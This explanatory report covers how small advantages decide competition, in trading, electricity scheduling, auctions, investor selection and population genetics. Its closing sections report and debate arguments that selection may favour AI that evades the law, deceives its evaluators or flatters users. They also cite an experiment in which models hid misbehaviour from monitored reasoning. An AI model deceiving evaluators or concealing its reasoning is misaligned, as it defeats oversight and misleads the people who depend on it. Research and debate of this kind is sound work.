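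A faster reaction helps a trader only if it gets their order in before a rival's. If every firm halves its reaction time, the same firm still wins the same £2, but all of them have paid for new equipment. A firm that takes 10 microseconds loses to one that takes 5, although it would have won easily when its rivals took milliseconds. Firms have spent money on microwave links, undersea cables and sites next to exchanges, while prices adjust only slightly sooner.

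Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute all compatible trades at a single price. The firm offering a share at £10.00 would usually have time to cancel the offer. If it didn't, the five buyers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards £10.02.

A trader with a 10-microsecond advantage would benefit only if the news came early enough for that trader to meet the deadline but too late for its rivals. With intervals of 100,000 microseconds, this would happen about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise, traders would compete on price, as the steel suppliers did, and would earn almost nothing from information that everyone had.

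### Paying power stations under near-optimal schedules

In wholesale electricity markets, the auctioneer's optimality gap can determine which firms make money. Many American system operators collect offers from power stations each day and decide which will run in each hour of the next day, a problem engineers call *unit commitment*. SEMO's *Solver Choice in the SEM* explains that one generator has 16 possible on-off schedules over four periods, and two have 16 × 16, or 256. With 1,000 generators and 24 hours, the number of combinations has more than 7,000 digits.

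Electricity grid operators have only a few hours to schedule power stations, so their software stops once it can prove that its schedule is within a small tolerance of the lowest possible cost. When a single utility owned all the stations, this gap only made electricity slightly more expensive to produce. With many owners, the choice between two schedules with nearly equal costs can also change the market price.

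Suppose a town needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour. A large station can supply up to 95 MWh at $20 each, and a small one can supply the other 5 at $60 each. Alternatively, a medium station can supply exactly 20 MWh for a total of $601, leaving 80 for the large station. The market price is the cost of getting one more MWh from the stations that are running.

| | Large and small stations | Large and medium stations |
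|---|---|---|
| Total cost of production | $2,200 | $2,201 |
| Market price per MWh | $60 | $20 |
| Total paid by customers | $6,000 | $2,201 |
| Profit of the large station | $3,800 | $0 |

The second schedule costs 0.05% more, but it eliminates the large station's profit. The price falls to $20 because that station now has spare capacity and could supply another MWh for that amount. Customers also pay the medium station an extra $201, because selling 20 MWh at $20 does not cover its costs.

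*Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) identified this problem in a study of 17 generating units that used data from a Californian utility. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) studied it again using offers from 276 units in New England. It used an older solution method to find eleven schedules that cost between 0.5% and 1.8% more than the cheapest. Each changed the earnings of at least 109 units. In one hour, the price under each of the eleven was more than $45 per MWh higher than under the cheapest schedule.

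A better solver did not reliably fix this. The first schedule from a newer method was within 0.005% of the lowest cost, but its price in one hour was $114.95 instead of $59.72. Two units with identical offers had the same running times in the cheapest schedule but different ones in all five of the method's near-optimal schedules.

Most operators make side payments, known as *make-whole payments*, to units whose revenue does not cover their offered costs. In a simplified model of the New England market, these payments removed almost all the differences in earnings between the newer method's schedules and the cheapest one. They were less effective in a more realistic model, where cutting the optimality gap from 0.13% to 0.06% increased the average error in units' earnings from 4 to 19 cents per MWh, even with the payments. Make-whole payments protect a station from a loss but do not replace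 a missed profit, such as the large station's $3,800.

Sioshansi and colleagues concluded that only an exact optimum would remove the problem. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018), in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, replied that the size of the problem depends on how the operator sets prices. They found 100 schedules within 0.1% of the lowest cost for a model with 1,011 generators. The most expensive schedule cost about $28,000 more than the cheapest, out of a total of $29.5 million. Under the usual pricing rule, customers' payments for energy varied by $7.7 million, more than 270 times the difference in cost. Under a rule called approximate convex hull pricing, those payments were the same for all 100 schedules.

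That rule sets prices as if stations could be partly switched on, and the prices don't depend on which schedule the operator has chosen. In the town, a partly switched-on medium station could supply the last 5 MWh at its average cost of $30.05. That becomes the price under both schedules, and the large station earns $955 under one and $804 under the other, a difference of $151 instead of $3,800.

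However, under this rule, over 40% of generators in the larger model could have earned more by departing from the operator's schedule, compared with 13% under the usual rule, though the typical gain would have been smaller. Owners could instead decide for themselves when to run their stations. Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill, in *The Cost of Anarchy in Self-Commitment Based Electricity Markets*, note that this avoids some of the incentive problems but loses some of the efficiency of a central schedule.

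The incentive problems arise because an owner may misstate a station's costs or operating limits in the hope of getting a more profitable schedule.

### When approximation rewards false bids

Economists designed the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction so that bidders would have no reason to misstate what they are willing to pay. Each bidder reports its value for every combination of items. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. If there is only one item, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

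Suppose the auctioneer chooses allocation o. Bidder i's payoff is then

vᵢ(o) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼ(o) − hᵢ,

where vᵢ is its true value, the wⱼ are the other bidders' reported values and hᵢ is the total value the others would have received without it. Bidder i cannot influence hᵢ, so it wants the auctioneer to maximize the sum of the first two terms. If it reports truthfully, an auctioneer who finds the best allocation will do exactly that.

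With many items, finding the best allocation is NP-hard. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) shows that if the auctioneer uses an approximate algorithm but keeps the VCG payment formula, a bidder can gain from a false report that leads the algorithm to a better allocation.

Suppose a government is selling a northern and a southern radio licence. A national company would pay 100 for both but nothing for one alone. A northern firm and a southern firm would each pay 51 for the licence in their own region. The best allocation is worth 102. An auctioneer who accepts the highest bid first gives both licences to the national company, for a total of 100 and an optimality gap of about 2%. But if the northern firm reports 101 instead of 51, the auctioneer accepts its bid first and then the southern firm's. The northern firm pays 100 − 51 = 49 for a licence it values at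 51, so it gains 2, the same amount by which the original allocation fell short of the best one.

This false bid improves the allocation, but the northern firm has to guess what the others will do. If it reported 150 and the national company's true value were 120, the northern firm would win the licence and pay 120 − 51 = 69, a loss of 18.

Nisan and Ronen use an extreme example to show how unstable the bidding can become. In it, the algorithm always sells a single item to the second-highest bidder for the amount of the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore like to bid less than Bob, who would then like to bid less than Alice, and even Carol might win.

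Under the payoff formula, if the others' reports stay the same, a bidder can gain by lying at most the difference between the best possible total and the total that the algorithm finds when the bidder is honest. With $10 billion of items for sale, a gap of 0.1% could still be worth $10 million to a single bidder.

Bringing an auction's allocation closer to the optimum does not necessarily make honest bidding the best strategy. Nisan and Ronen proved that a truthful VCG-based auction that is not always optimal will sometimes fail to give an item to the only bidder who wants it. They also studied problems in which the auctioneer tries to assign tasks at the lowest total cost, such as choosing links to carry a message through a network. For a broad class of these problems, a truthful VCG-based method must either be exactly optimal or sometimes produce results arbitrarily far from the optimum.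 They left open whether similar results hold when bidders' values have an upper limit or when the algorithm makes random choices.

One repair is to consider only a small set of allocations that the auctioneer can search completely. For example, the auctioneer could always sell all the items together to the highest bidder. Bidders then have no reason to lie, but if ten bidders each want a different item and all value their items equally, the sale achieves only a tenth of the possible value.

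Nisan and Ronen's *second-chance mechanism* lets bidders suggest other inputs for the algorithm to try. The northern firm could truthfully report 51 and ask the auctioneer to also try a bid of 101. The auctioneer would adopt the new allocation only if it had a higher total under the values actually reported. The firm could therefore correct the algorithm's mistake without risking the loss of 18. A bidder who knows of a profitable lie can submit it as a suggestion instead, although this does not guarantee that honesty is always best.

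Auctioneers can also use randomness. *Amplified Hardness of Approximation for VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2009) defines a *universally truthful* auction as a random choice among truthful auctions, so bidding honestly is the best strategy whichever auction is drawn. A weaker condition, *truthfulness in expectation*, requires only that honesty give the highest average payoff, so a bidder who learned the result of the draw in advance might do better by lying.

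## Compounding: when a small edge grows with time

The steel supplier with costs of 98 earned about 2 a tonne against a rival with costs of 100. If its owners take that money as dividends, the edge is worth about 2 a tonne every year. If they use it to build another furnace, the supplier can sell more steel next year and earn the same margin on the extra tonnes.

### How long the ratio takes to double

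Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. One grows by 11% per period and the other by 10%. After t periods, the ratio of their capital is

(1.11/1.10)ᵗ ≈ 1.0091ᵗ.

If two firms start with equal capital and one grows 11% per period while the other grows 10%, the faster firm has only 52.3% of their combined capital after ten periods. A rival that started with 10% more capital would still be ahead. The ratio of the faster firm's capital to the slower firm's doubles every ln 2/ln(1.11/1.10) periods, or about 77. The faster firm has 99% of the combined capital when the ratio reaches 99, after ln 99/ln(1.11/1.10) periods, or about 508.

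If both firms paid out their earnings instead, neither would grow, and the better one would always earn 10% more than the other.

Whether the edge matters therefore depends on how many times the firms can reinvest before conditions change. If a period is a year, the ratio takes 77 years to double, and by then the product may no longer exist. If a period is a week, it doubles in about a year and a half.

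Luck slows the process. If random variation in the firms' relative growth has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points per period, the faster firm has a 61% chance of being ahead after 10 periods, 82% after 100 and 96% after 400. The faster firm may also go bankrupt before its edge has compounded much, just as a useful gene can die out by chance while it is rare.

### Betting on a coin

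Some economists have argued that compounding weeds out poor decision-makers, as markets shift wealth towards people who decide well until only they matter. Milton Friedman used this idea, the *market selection hypothesis*, in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. Armen Alchian had made a weaker claim in 1950, that "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007). In this report's terms, survival depends on the edge over actual rivals, not on the optimality gap.

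Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, analyze a model that amounts to repeated betting on a coin. Suppose two investors start with $100 each and bet all their money on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails according to the probability they assign to each. After the toss, they share the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the side that came up. This way of dividing the money, known as the Kelly rule, maximizes the growth rate each investor expects.

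The coin is fair. One investor knows this and bets $50 on each side. The other thinks heads has a 55% chance and so bets $55 on heads and $45 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the accurate investor gets 50/105 of the $200, or $95.24. If it lands tails, she gets 50/95, or $105.26. She gains 25 cents on average.

Heads multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.909 and tails multiplies it by 1.111, so one of each raises it by about 1%. The general formula uses *relative entropy*, which measures how far a belief is from the truth. If heads has a true probability of p and an investor believes it is q, the relative entropy is

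I(q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

I(q) is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. On average, the logarithm of the wealth ratio rises by I(q₂) − I(q₁) per toss, where q₁ is the first investor's belief and q₂ the second's. Here the rise is about 0.005 per toss, so the ratio typically doubles in about 138 tosses. The accurate investor has a 72% chance of being ahead at that point and a 99% chance after 2,000 tosses.

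Near the truth, relative entropy grows with the square of the error, so the growth rate also has a flat maximum around the correct belief. If the second investor had thought the chance was 51%, the ratio would have taken about 3,500 tosses to double, 25 times as long.

The investor who wins can still be wrong about the odds. If the true chance of heads were 50% and the two investors believed it was 52% and 55%, the first would eventually own nearly everything. The price of a claim paying $1 on heads is the average of the investors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth, so it would settle at 52 cents even though the claim is worth 50.

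### Patience, learning and other conditions

In 1992 Blume and Easley compared investors who follow fixed rules for saving and betting, and found that if one investor's rule always gives the highest expected growth in wealth share, that investor ends up with all the wealth. This growth depends on saving as much as on judgement. Suppose the accurate investor reinvests 95% of her wealth after each toss and spends the rest, while the one who puts the chance at 55% reinvests 95.5%. His extra saving outweighs his mistake, so her share of the wealth shrinks towards zero, though very slowly.

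In a later paper, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study investors who choose their own saving and bets to suit their preferences. They show that investors with accurate beliefs outlast the others if all are equally patient, the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, and markets are *complete*, meaning that people can bet on every event that affects them. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

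An investor who learns from experience can lose to rivals even when they all end up with the right beliefs. An investor who has to estimate more unknown quantities learns more slowly, and Blume and Easley show that this delay is enough to drive that investor out of the market. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) expresses the condition for survival in terms of *regret*, the growth an investor has missed by not using the best fixed strategy in hindsight. An investor survives only if its total regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. If two learning programs both have regret that grows only with the logarithm of time, which computer scientists consider very good, the one whose regret is a larger multiple of that logarithm still loses almost everything.

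The fastest learner in their model starts with a short list of possible explanations, including the true one, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But if the true explanation is missing from the list, or the learner makes tiny random errors in each update, a slower but more flexible learner will eventually take its wealth. The fast learner can also suffer large losses when conditions change, because it has almost ruled out the explanation that is now correct.

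### Mistaken investors who survive

Investors who trade on mistaken beliefs, or *noise traders*, may grow richer than those with accurate beliefs if their mistakes lead them to take more risk. Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who keeps a fraction f of her wealth in shares adds roughly 0.05f − 0.02f² to her long-run growth rate. A cautious investor might choose f = 0.6, which adds 2.28 points. An equally cautious investor who underestimates the variance by a third would choose f = 0.9 and add 2.88 points. After about 115 years, his wealth would typically have doubled relative to hers.

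She prefers a safer portfolio to a faster-growing one, so her choice is not a mistake. His error happens to push him towards the growth-maximizing choice of f = 1.25, which requires borrowing. A much larger error would hurt him, because at f = 2.5 the extra growth is zero.

In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed that noise traders can come to dominate a market with probability close to one, even though they take too much risk and spend more. Their model assumes that noise traders do not affect prices. Blume and Easley object that traders who dominated a market would move its prices, and accurate traders could then profit from the errors.

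They also reject the argument that noise traders can thrive as a group even though each of them is likely to fail. Suppose each trader's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 every period with equal chances. After 100 periods, the expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but more than half the traders will have about 0.5% of their starting wealth or less. The average is high because a few traders make enormous gains. An infinite group would always contain such winners, but in a finite group every trader eventually loses almost everything.

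Incomplete markets give noise traders a better chance. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two people can save only by buying a single asset. One correctly expects it to double her money, while the other expects it to triple his, so he saves more. She cannot bet against him, and her share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 2.5% within nine periods.

Even where selection works, it may take too long to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) concludes from calibrated examples that selection is "excessively slow", and that slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly mistaken beliefs dominate. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), accurate investors die before their edge pays off, and the richest people at any time are those whose bold bets recently succeeded.

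A trader who has lost nearly all their wealth can still influence prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) gives an example in which a pessimist with almost nothing left still makes share prices about five times as volatile over a wide range of outcomes. The pessimist bets on economic disasters, and the prices of bets on those unlikely events strongly affect today's share prices.

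### When early luck chooses the winner

A technology can also grow because people already use it. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, gives the example of railway gauge, where a railway gains more from a particular track width when more of the lines it connects to use the same width. Economists call this *increasing returns* to adoption.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the competition that results. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them value A at 10.5 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8.5 and B at 10. Each purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for all later buyers. A starts out better on average, at 9.5 against 9 for B.

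At first, people buy what they prefer, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. Once A leads by 16 buyers, even those who prefer B choose A, and once B leads by 26, everyone chooses B. The chance that A reaches its threshold first is 26/(16 + 26), or 62%, so B, the worse technology, wins 38% of the time. If each earlier buyer instead reduced a technology's value by 0.1, neither could lead by more than 26, and the two would end up sharing the market almost equally.

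Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse. When B first gets 26 ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would persuade the next buyer who prefers A to choose A. After another 100 people have bought B, the subsidy would have to exceed 10. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), compares this to the side of the road people drive on. Chance may decide which side becomes the convention, but small inducements to individual drivers will not change it.

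Economists disagree about how often inferior technologies win in practice. The research institute IIASA, which published the working paper, gives the examples of the QWERTY keyboard, which it calls inefficient, and the VHS videotape, which beat the technically better Beta format. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged both stories in the 1990s. They argued that the tests favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were badly designed, and that its inventor, August Dvorak, had been involved in some of them. VHS tapes could record for longer than Beta tapes, which mattered to people who wanted to tape a whole film. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, these cases are poor evidence that markets lock in bad products. The mechanism does not depend on them, since a convention can become hard to change even when the alternatives are equally good.

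### What stops an edge from compounding

Reinvestment often brings diminishing returns. Suppose a firm's output rises with the square root of its capital, so that four times the capital yields only twice the output. If one firm gets 10% more output than its rival from the same amount of capital, and both reinvest the same share of output, its lead in capital will level off at 21%.

Other edges cannot expand. A high-frequency trading firm that already wins most of the races to take outdated share offers cannot double its profits by doubling its capital, because the number of races is limited.

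An edge must also last. If the firm growing at 11% slows to 10% after ten periods, it stays 9.5% larger than its rival, but its percentage lead stops growing. A large lead does not prove a lasting edge, because luck compounds too. If one investor believed the fair coin had a 45% chance of heads and another believed it had a 55% chance, their errors would be equally large, and neither would have an edge. But each toss would multiply one investor's wealth relative to the other's by 1.22, and after 100 tosses with 55 heads, the investor who believed 55% would be more than seven times as rich as the other.

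Rivals may copy whatever makes the leader better, and copying is often cheaper than discovery. Suppose the firm growing at 10% also closes 5% of the gap each period by imitation, where the gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the two firms' capital. The leader's advantage then levels off at about 20%, which gives it 54.5% of the combined capital instead of nearly all of it.

The outcome depends on whether people learn faster than they trade. Blume and Easley suggest that in a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade. In large financial markets they may trade much faster than they learn, which leaves more time for wealth to shift towards the better investors.

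A lead can also feed itself, as when a firm spends the extra profit from better products on research, or a laboratory uses AI to improve its next AI. Let L be the size of the lead. Suppose that in each period reinvestment adds a fraction a of the lead, imitation removes a fraction m, and decay, such as equipment wearing out or skilled staff leaving, removes a fraction d. The next period's lead is

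(1 + a − m − d)L,

so the lead compounds only if a > m + d. With a at 10%, m at 5% and d at 2%, a lead of 2% grows to 4% in about 23 periods. If rivals learn to copy three times as fast, the same lead halves in about ten periods, even though the leader reinvests at the same rate as before.

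## Natural selection as a model of competition between slightly different agents

A new gene variant usually starts as a single copy and can be lost if its carrier dies before reproducing, whereas two firms that start with equal capital can both survive a run of bad luck. Population geneticists have worked out how often a slightly better variant survives this early stage. Several writers have applied the theory of natural selection to competing AI systems.

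The *selection coefficient*, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage of one variant over another per generation. In a population of constant size, each member leaves one surviving offspring on average, so carriers of a new variant with s = 0.01 leave 1.01. *Fixation* occurs when one variant replaces all others.

### Why one copy usually dies out

Suppose the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern when many independent events each have a small chance of happening. A carrier that leaves 1.01 offspring on average will leave none 36% of the time. If it leaves one or two, they may leave none themselves. After ten generations, the variant has disappeared in 83% of cases.

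Let p be the chance that the carrier's line survives indefinitely. kr-colab's *Probabilities of fixation* calculates p by noting that a line dies out only if the lines of all the offspring die out. With x offspring, this has probability (1 − p)ˣ. Averaging over a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s gives

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p).

When p is small, the right-hand side is approximately 1 − (1 + s)p + ½(1 + s)²p². Cancelling the 1s and dividing by p leaves s ≈ ½(1 + s)²p, so p ≈ 2s/(1 + s)², or about 2s.

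The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published this result in 1927. A variant with a 1% advantage dies out about 98% of the time, and even one with a 10% advantage dies out 82% of the time. Population size doesn't appear in the formula because variants that die out nearly always do so while they are still rare.

Luck matters more when the number of offspring varies more. In *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2021), Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues prove for a broad class of models that the chance of fixation is about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. For a Poisson distribution, the variance is about 1. Suppose instead that each copy of a computer program has a 1.01% chance of leading to 100 further copies and otherwise leads to none. The average is still 1.01, but the variance is about 100, so a single copy's chance of lasting success falls from about 2%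 to 0.02%.

### Kimura's and Moran's formulas

Haldane's result covers one copy in a very large population. Motoo Kimura found a formula for any starting share, x, in a population of N members. When each member carries one copy of the gene, the chance of fixation is approximately

(1 − e^(−2Nsx))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)).

For a single copy with a small advantage s in a large population, the probability of taking over is again about 2s. As s approaches zero, the probability approaches x, so a neutral variant takes over with a probability equal to its initial share.

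Kimura's formula approximates the Wright-Fisher model, in which each generation replaces the previous one all at once. The Moran process instead replaces one member at a time. At each step, one member reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a member picked at random (*Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes*, 2015).

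Let r = 1 + s be the fitness of the new variant relative to the old one. The number of copies, i, rises when a carrier reproduces and a non-carrier dies, and falls when the reverse happens. A rise is always r times as likely as a fall. With r = 1.01, 50.25% of changes are rises and 49.75% are falls.

These odds imply that the expected value of r^(−i) never changes. It starts at 1/r, because there is one copy. It ends at 1 if the variant dies out and at r^(−N) if the variant takes over. If φ is the chance of fixation, then 1/r = φr^(−N) + (1 − φ), which gives

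φ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^(−N)).

In a population of 1,000 (N), a variant with a 1% fitness advantage (r = 1.01) has a 0.99% chance of taking over (φ), compared with 0.1% for a neutral variant. The advantage makes the variant about ten times as likely to take over, but it still fails about 99% of the time.

Haldane's formula gives about 2% for the same advantage. The results differ because the number of offspring varies more in the Moran process. One member may die almost immediately while another lives long enough to reproduce many times, so the variance over a lifetime is 2 instead of 1. Putting σ² = 2 into the general formula gives s, half of Haldane's 2s. *The rate of multi-step evolution in Moran and Wright-Fisher populations* (2011) notes that researchers have applied Moran model results to Wright-Fisher populations without paying much attention to this distinction.

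### Starting with many copies

If a variant starts with k copies and each copy's line of descendants succeeds or fails independently, the variant disappears only if every line fails, so its chance of taking over is about 1 − e^(−2sk). Kimura's formula gives these chances for a population of 10,000.

| Copies at the start | Advantage of 1% | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |
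| 35 | 50% | 0.35% |
| 100 | 86% | 1% |
| 230 | 99% | 2.3% |

A variant that starts with 1% of the population takes over about 86% of the time, compared with 2% for a single copy. After the early stage, the variant's share grows almost as predictably as a faster-growing firm's.

A company that releases an AI agent to thousands of customers on the same day skips most of the risky phase. But the calculation assumes that copies fail independently, which may not be true of copies of an AI model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that copies often share the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and run on the same infrastructure. It cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. A single fault in shared weights or infrastructure could disable all of those agents.

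A variant with a 1% advantage needs about 460 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half of it. If there is also a 0.1% chance in each generation that a shared fault eliminates every copy, the variant has only a 63% chance of lasting that long, whether it started with 100 copies or 100,000.

### Advantages too small for selection

Random variation in reproduction, or *genetic drift*, also allows slightly harmful variants to spread. According to Kimura's formula, in a population of 1,000, a variant with a 0.01% advantage is only about 10% more likely to take over than a neutral one, and a variant with a 0.01% disadvantage is only about 10% less likely. A variant with a 1% advantage is 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, while one with a 1% disadvantage has practically no chance.

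Drift therefore overrides advantages well below 1/N. N is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift. It is usually smaller than the actual population, for example because a few individuals produce most of the offspring. Tomoko Ohta based her nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution on such small differences in the 1970s. Michael Lynch later used the term *drift barrier* for the point at which selection can no longer improve a trait, such as the accuracy of DNA copying, because the next improvement would give too small an advantage to overcome drift.

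The drift barrier leaves a larger error in a trait when fitness is nearly flat around its maximum. Suppose fitness falls with the square of the error, so that a 10% error reduces the number of offspring by 1% and a 1% error reduces it by 0.01%. With an effective population of 10,000, drift overrides advantages well below 0.01%, so selection can hardly correct errors smaller than about 1%.

Copying errors can also make a finely tuned design lose to a cruder one. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes this effect, called survival of the flattest. Suppose fitness depends on two traits and has two peaks. One is 10% higher but only five typical mutations wide, while the other is 20 mutations wide. Descendants of organisms on the narrow peak often land on its slopes. In Harris's formula, average fitness settles at 0.90 times the lower peak's height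 around the narrow peak and 0.95 times that height around the broad one, so the population on the broad peak wins. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

Beneficial mutations can also block one another. Suppose one bacterium acquires a mutation that gives it a 1% advantage, and another acquires a different mutation that gives it a 2% advantage. If bacteria only copy themselves, no descendant inherits both mutations, and the line with the 2% advantage eventually displaces the other. Geneticists call this *clonal interference*. In a sexual population, one descendant could inherit both mutations.

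Interference is common in large populations. If one in 100,000 births in a population of a million bacteria produces a new 1% improvement, ten improvements arise in each generation, and about one every five generations survives the early stage. Each survivor would need roughly 900 generations to reach half the population, so nearly 200 others would survive the early stage by then.

Finally, a variant's advantage may depend on how common it is. A gene that helps its carriers talk to one another is useless to the first carrier. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* notes that this makes fixation slower and less likely. Suppose a variant's advantage is 2% multiplied by its share of the population, so that it averages 1% as the variant spreads from zero to fixation. In a population of 10,000, a single copy takes over 0.16% of the time, compared with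 2% if the advantage were a constant 1%. A variant that starts with 100 copies takes over 16% of the time instead of 86%, but one that starts with 1,000 copies does so 95% of the time. A large launch is therefore especially valuable for a product that people want because others use it.

If a trait is most useful when it is rare, several variants can persist indefinitely. And if variant A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no variant is the best.

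### Five companies or a million customers

Applying these formulas to business requires deciding what counts as an individual. Suppose five equally large companies compete in a Moran process, so that one company at a time fails and a copy of another replaces it. A company with a 1% advantage has a 20.4% chance of eventually taking the whole market, compared with 20% if it had no advantage.

Suppose instead that the five companies have 200,000 customers each, and that one customer at a time switches to the product another customer uses. The same 1% advantage now makes victory almost certain, because luck affects one customer at a time and averages out. Real markets have both this kind of luck and the kind in the first case, where a lawsuit or failed factory can destroy a whole company.

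Selection also requires inheritance. A restaurant chain may copy its most profitable branch, but if that branch's success depends on one talented manager, the new branches will not inherit it. A better method can also spread because rivals copy it, in which case the firm that invented it may not grow.

### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. His two main premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

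Hendrycks supports the first premise with three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how many descendants they have, and the descendants must inherit them. Many different AI systems exist, some are more successful than others, and developers keep and copy the features of successful ones. People could still decide which features to keep, but Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to push them into handing over decisions and dropping safety checks. He adds that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, and an AI generation could take minutes.

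He calls AIs selfish when they expand their influence at the expense of humans, even if they have no selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand.

Hendrycks compares an agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and companies will tend to copy it. Among animals, cooperation can evolve when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks argues that these mechanisms are unlikely to make advanced AIs cooperate with humans. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

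This argument works even if the advantage is small, as long as it lasts. If evading the law gave an agent a 1% advantage per generation, the agent would take about 460 generations to go from 1% of the market to half. Its owners, customers and regulators would have to not reverse the advantage in that time.

### Breeders and wild populations

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing, so many breeds are gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection to include breeding but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. AI systems are still domesticated in their sense, because people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. They add that domesticated AI systems aren't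 necessarily safe, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AIs for lethality.

They also argue that AI development differs from biological evolution because engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and unrelated lines of AI systems borrow features from one another. These differences make one line less likely to displace the others through gradual selection. But harmful features can still spread, because companies can copy a rival's profitable but dangerous feature as easily as a safe one.

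*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive, the opposite of selfish. It identifies flattery as the danger, as when a chatbot confirms a user's unrealistic beliefs. If so, selection by users can favour systems that please people without helping them.

The Price equation, which Harris uses, separates the effects of selection and imperfect inheritance. If z measures a trait and f is fitness, the average of z changes in each generation by

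Cov(f/f̄, z) + the average change in z from parent to offspring,

where f̄ is average fitness, Cov is the covariance across the population, and parents count in proportion to their offspring. Suppose half of all AI agents cut legal corners and leave 1% more copies than the rest. Selection raises their share by 0.25 percentage points per generation. If developers retrain 1% of the copies to obey the law, this lowers the share by 0.5 points, so corner-cutting declines. If they retrain only 0.5%, the two effects cancel and the share stays at about half.

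Developers can correct only what they notice. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If deceiving the evaluators adds to fitness, evolution selects for both usefulness and deception. For example, an honest AI might score 10 for usefulness, while a deceptive one scores 9.9 but gains 0.2 by misleading its evaluators, giving it a 1% advantage. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective measures of performance instead of human judgement. He also shows that, without further assumptions, fitness need not increase at all, because a successful AI may design worse successors.

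There is some evidence that training can favour concealment. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This happened during training, not through competition among released systems. Such training repeatedly adjusts a model to score better on an objective, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) considers it the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful AI systems.

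The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the argument in April 2026. They distinguished between "breeder" settings, where humans control reproduction, and open "ecosystem" settings. After Boudry objected that AI was still domesticated, they answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong. Evaluators can test only a complex system's outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For instance, if a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing it, but a million uses will produce about ten failures.

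In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding their genes. He also argues that a deployed language model has no interest in deceiving anyone, because deception does not affect its future propagation. This second argument is doubtful if developers use customers' ratings or sales to decide which models to build on.

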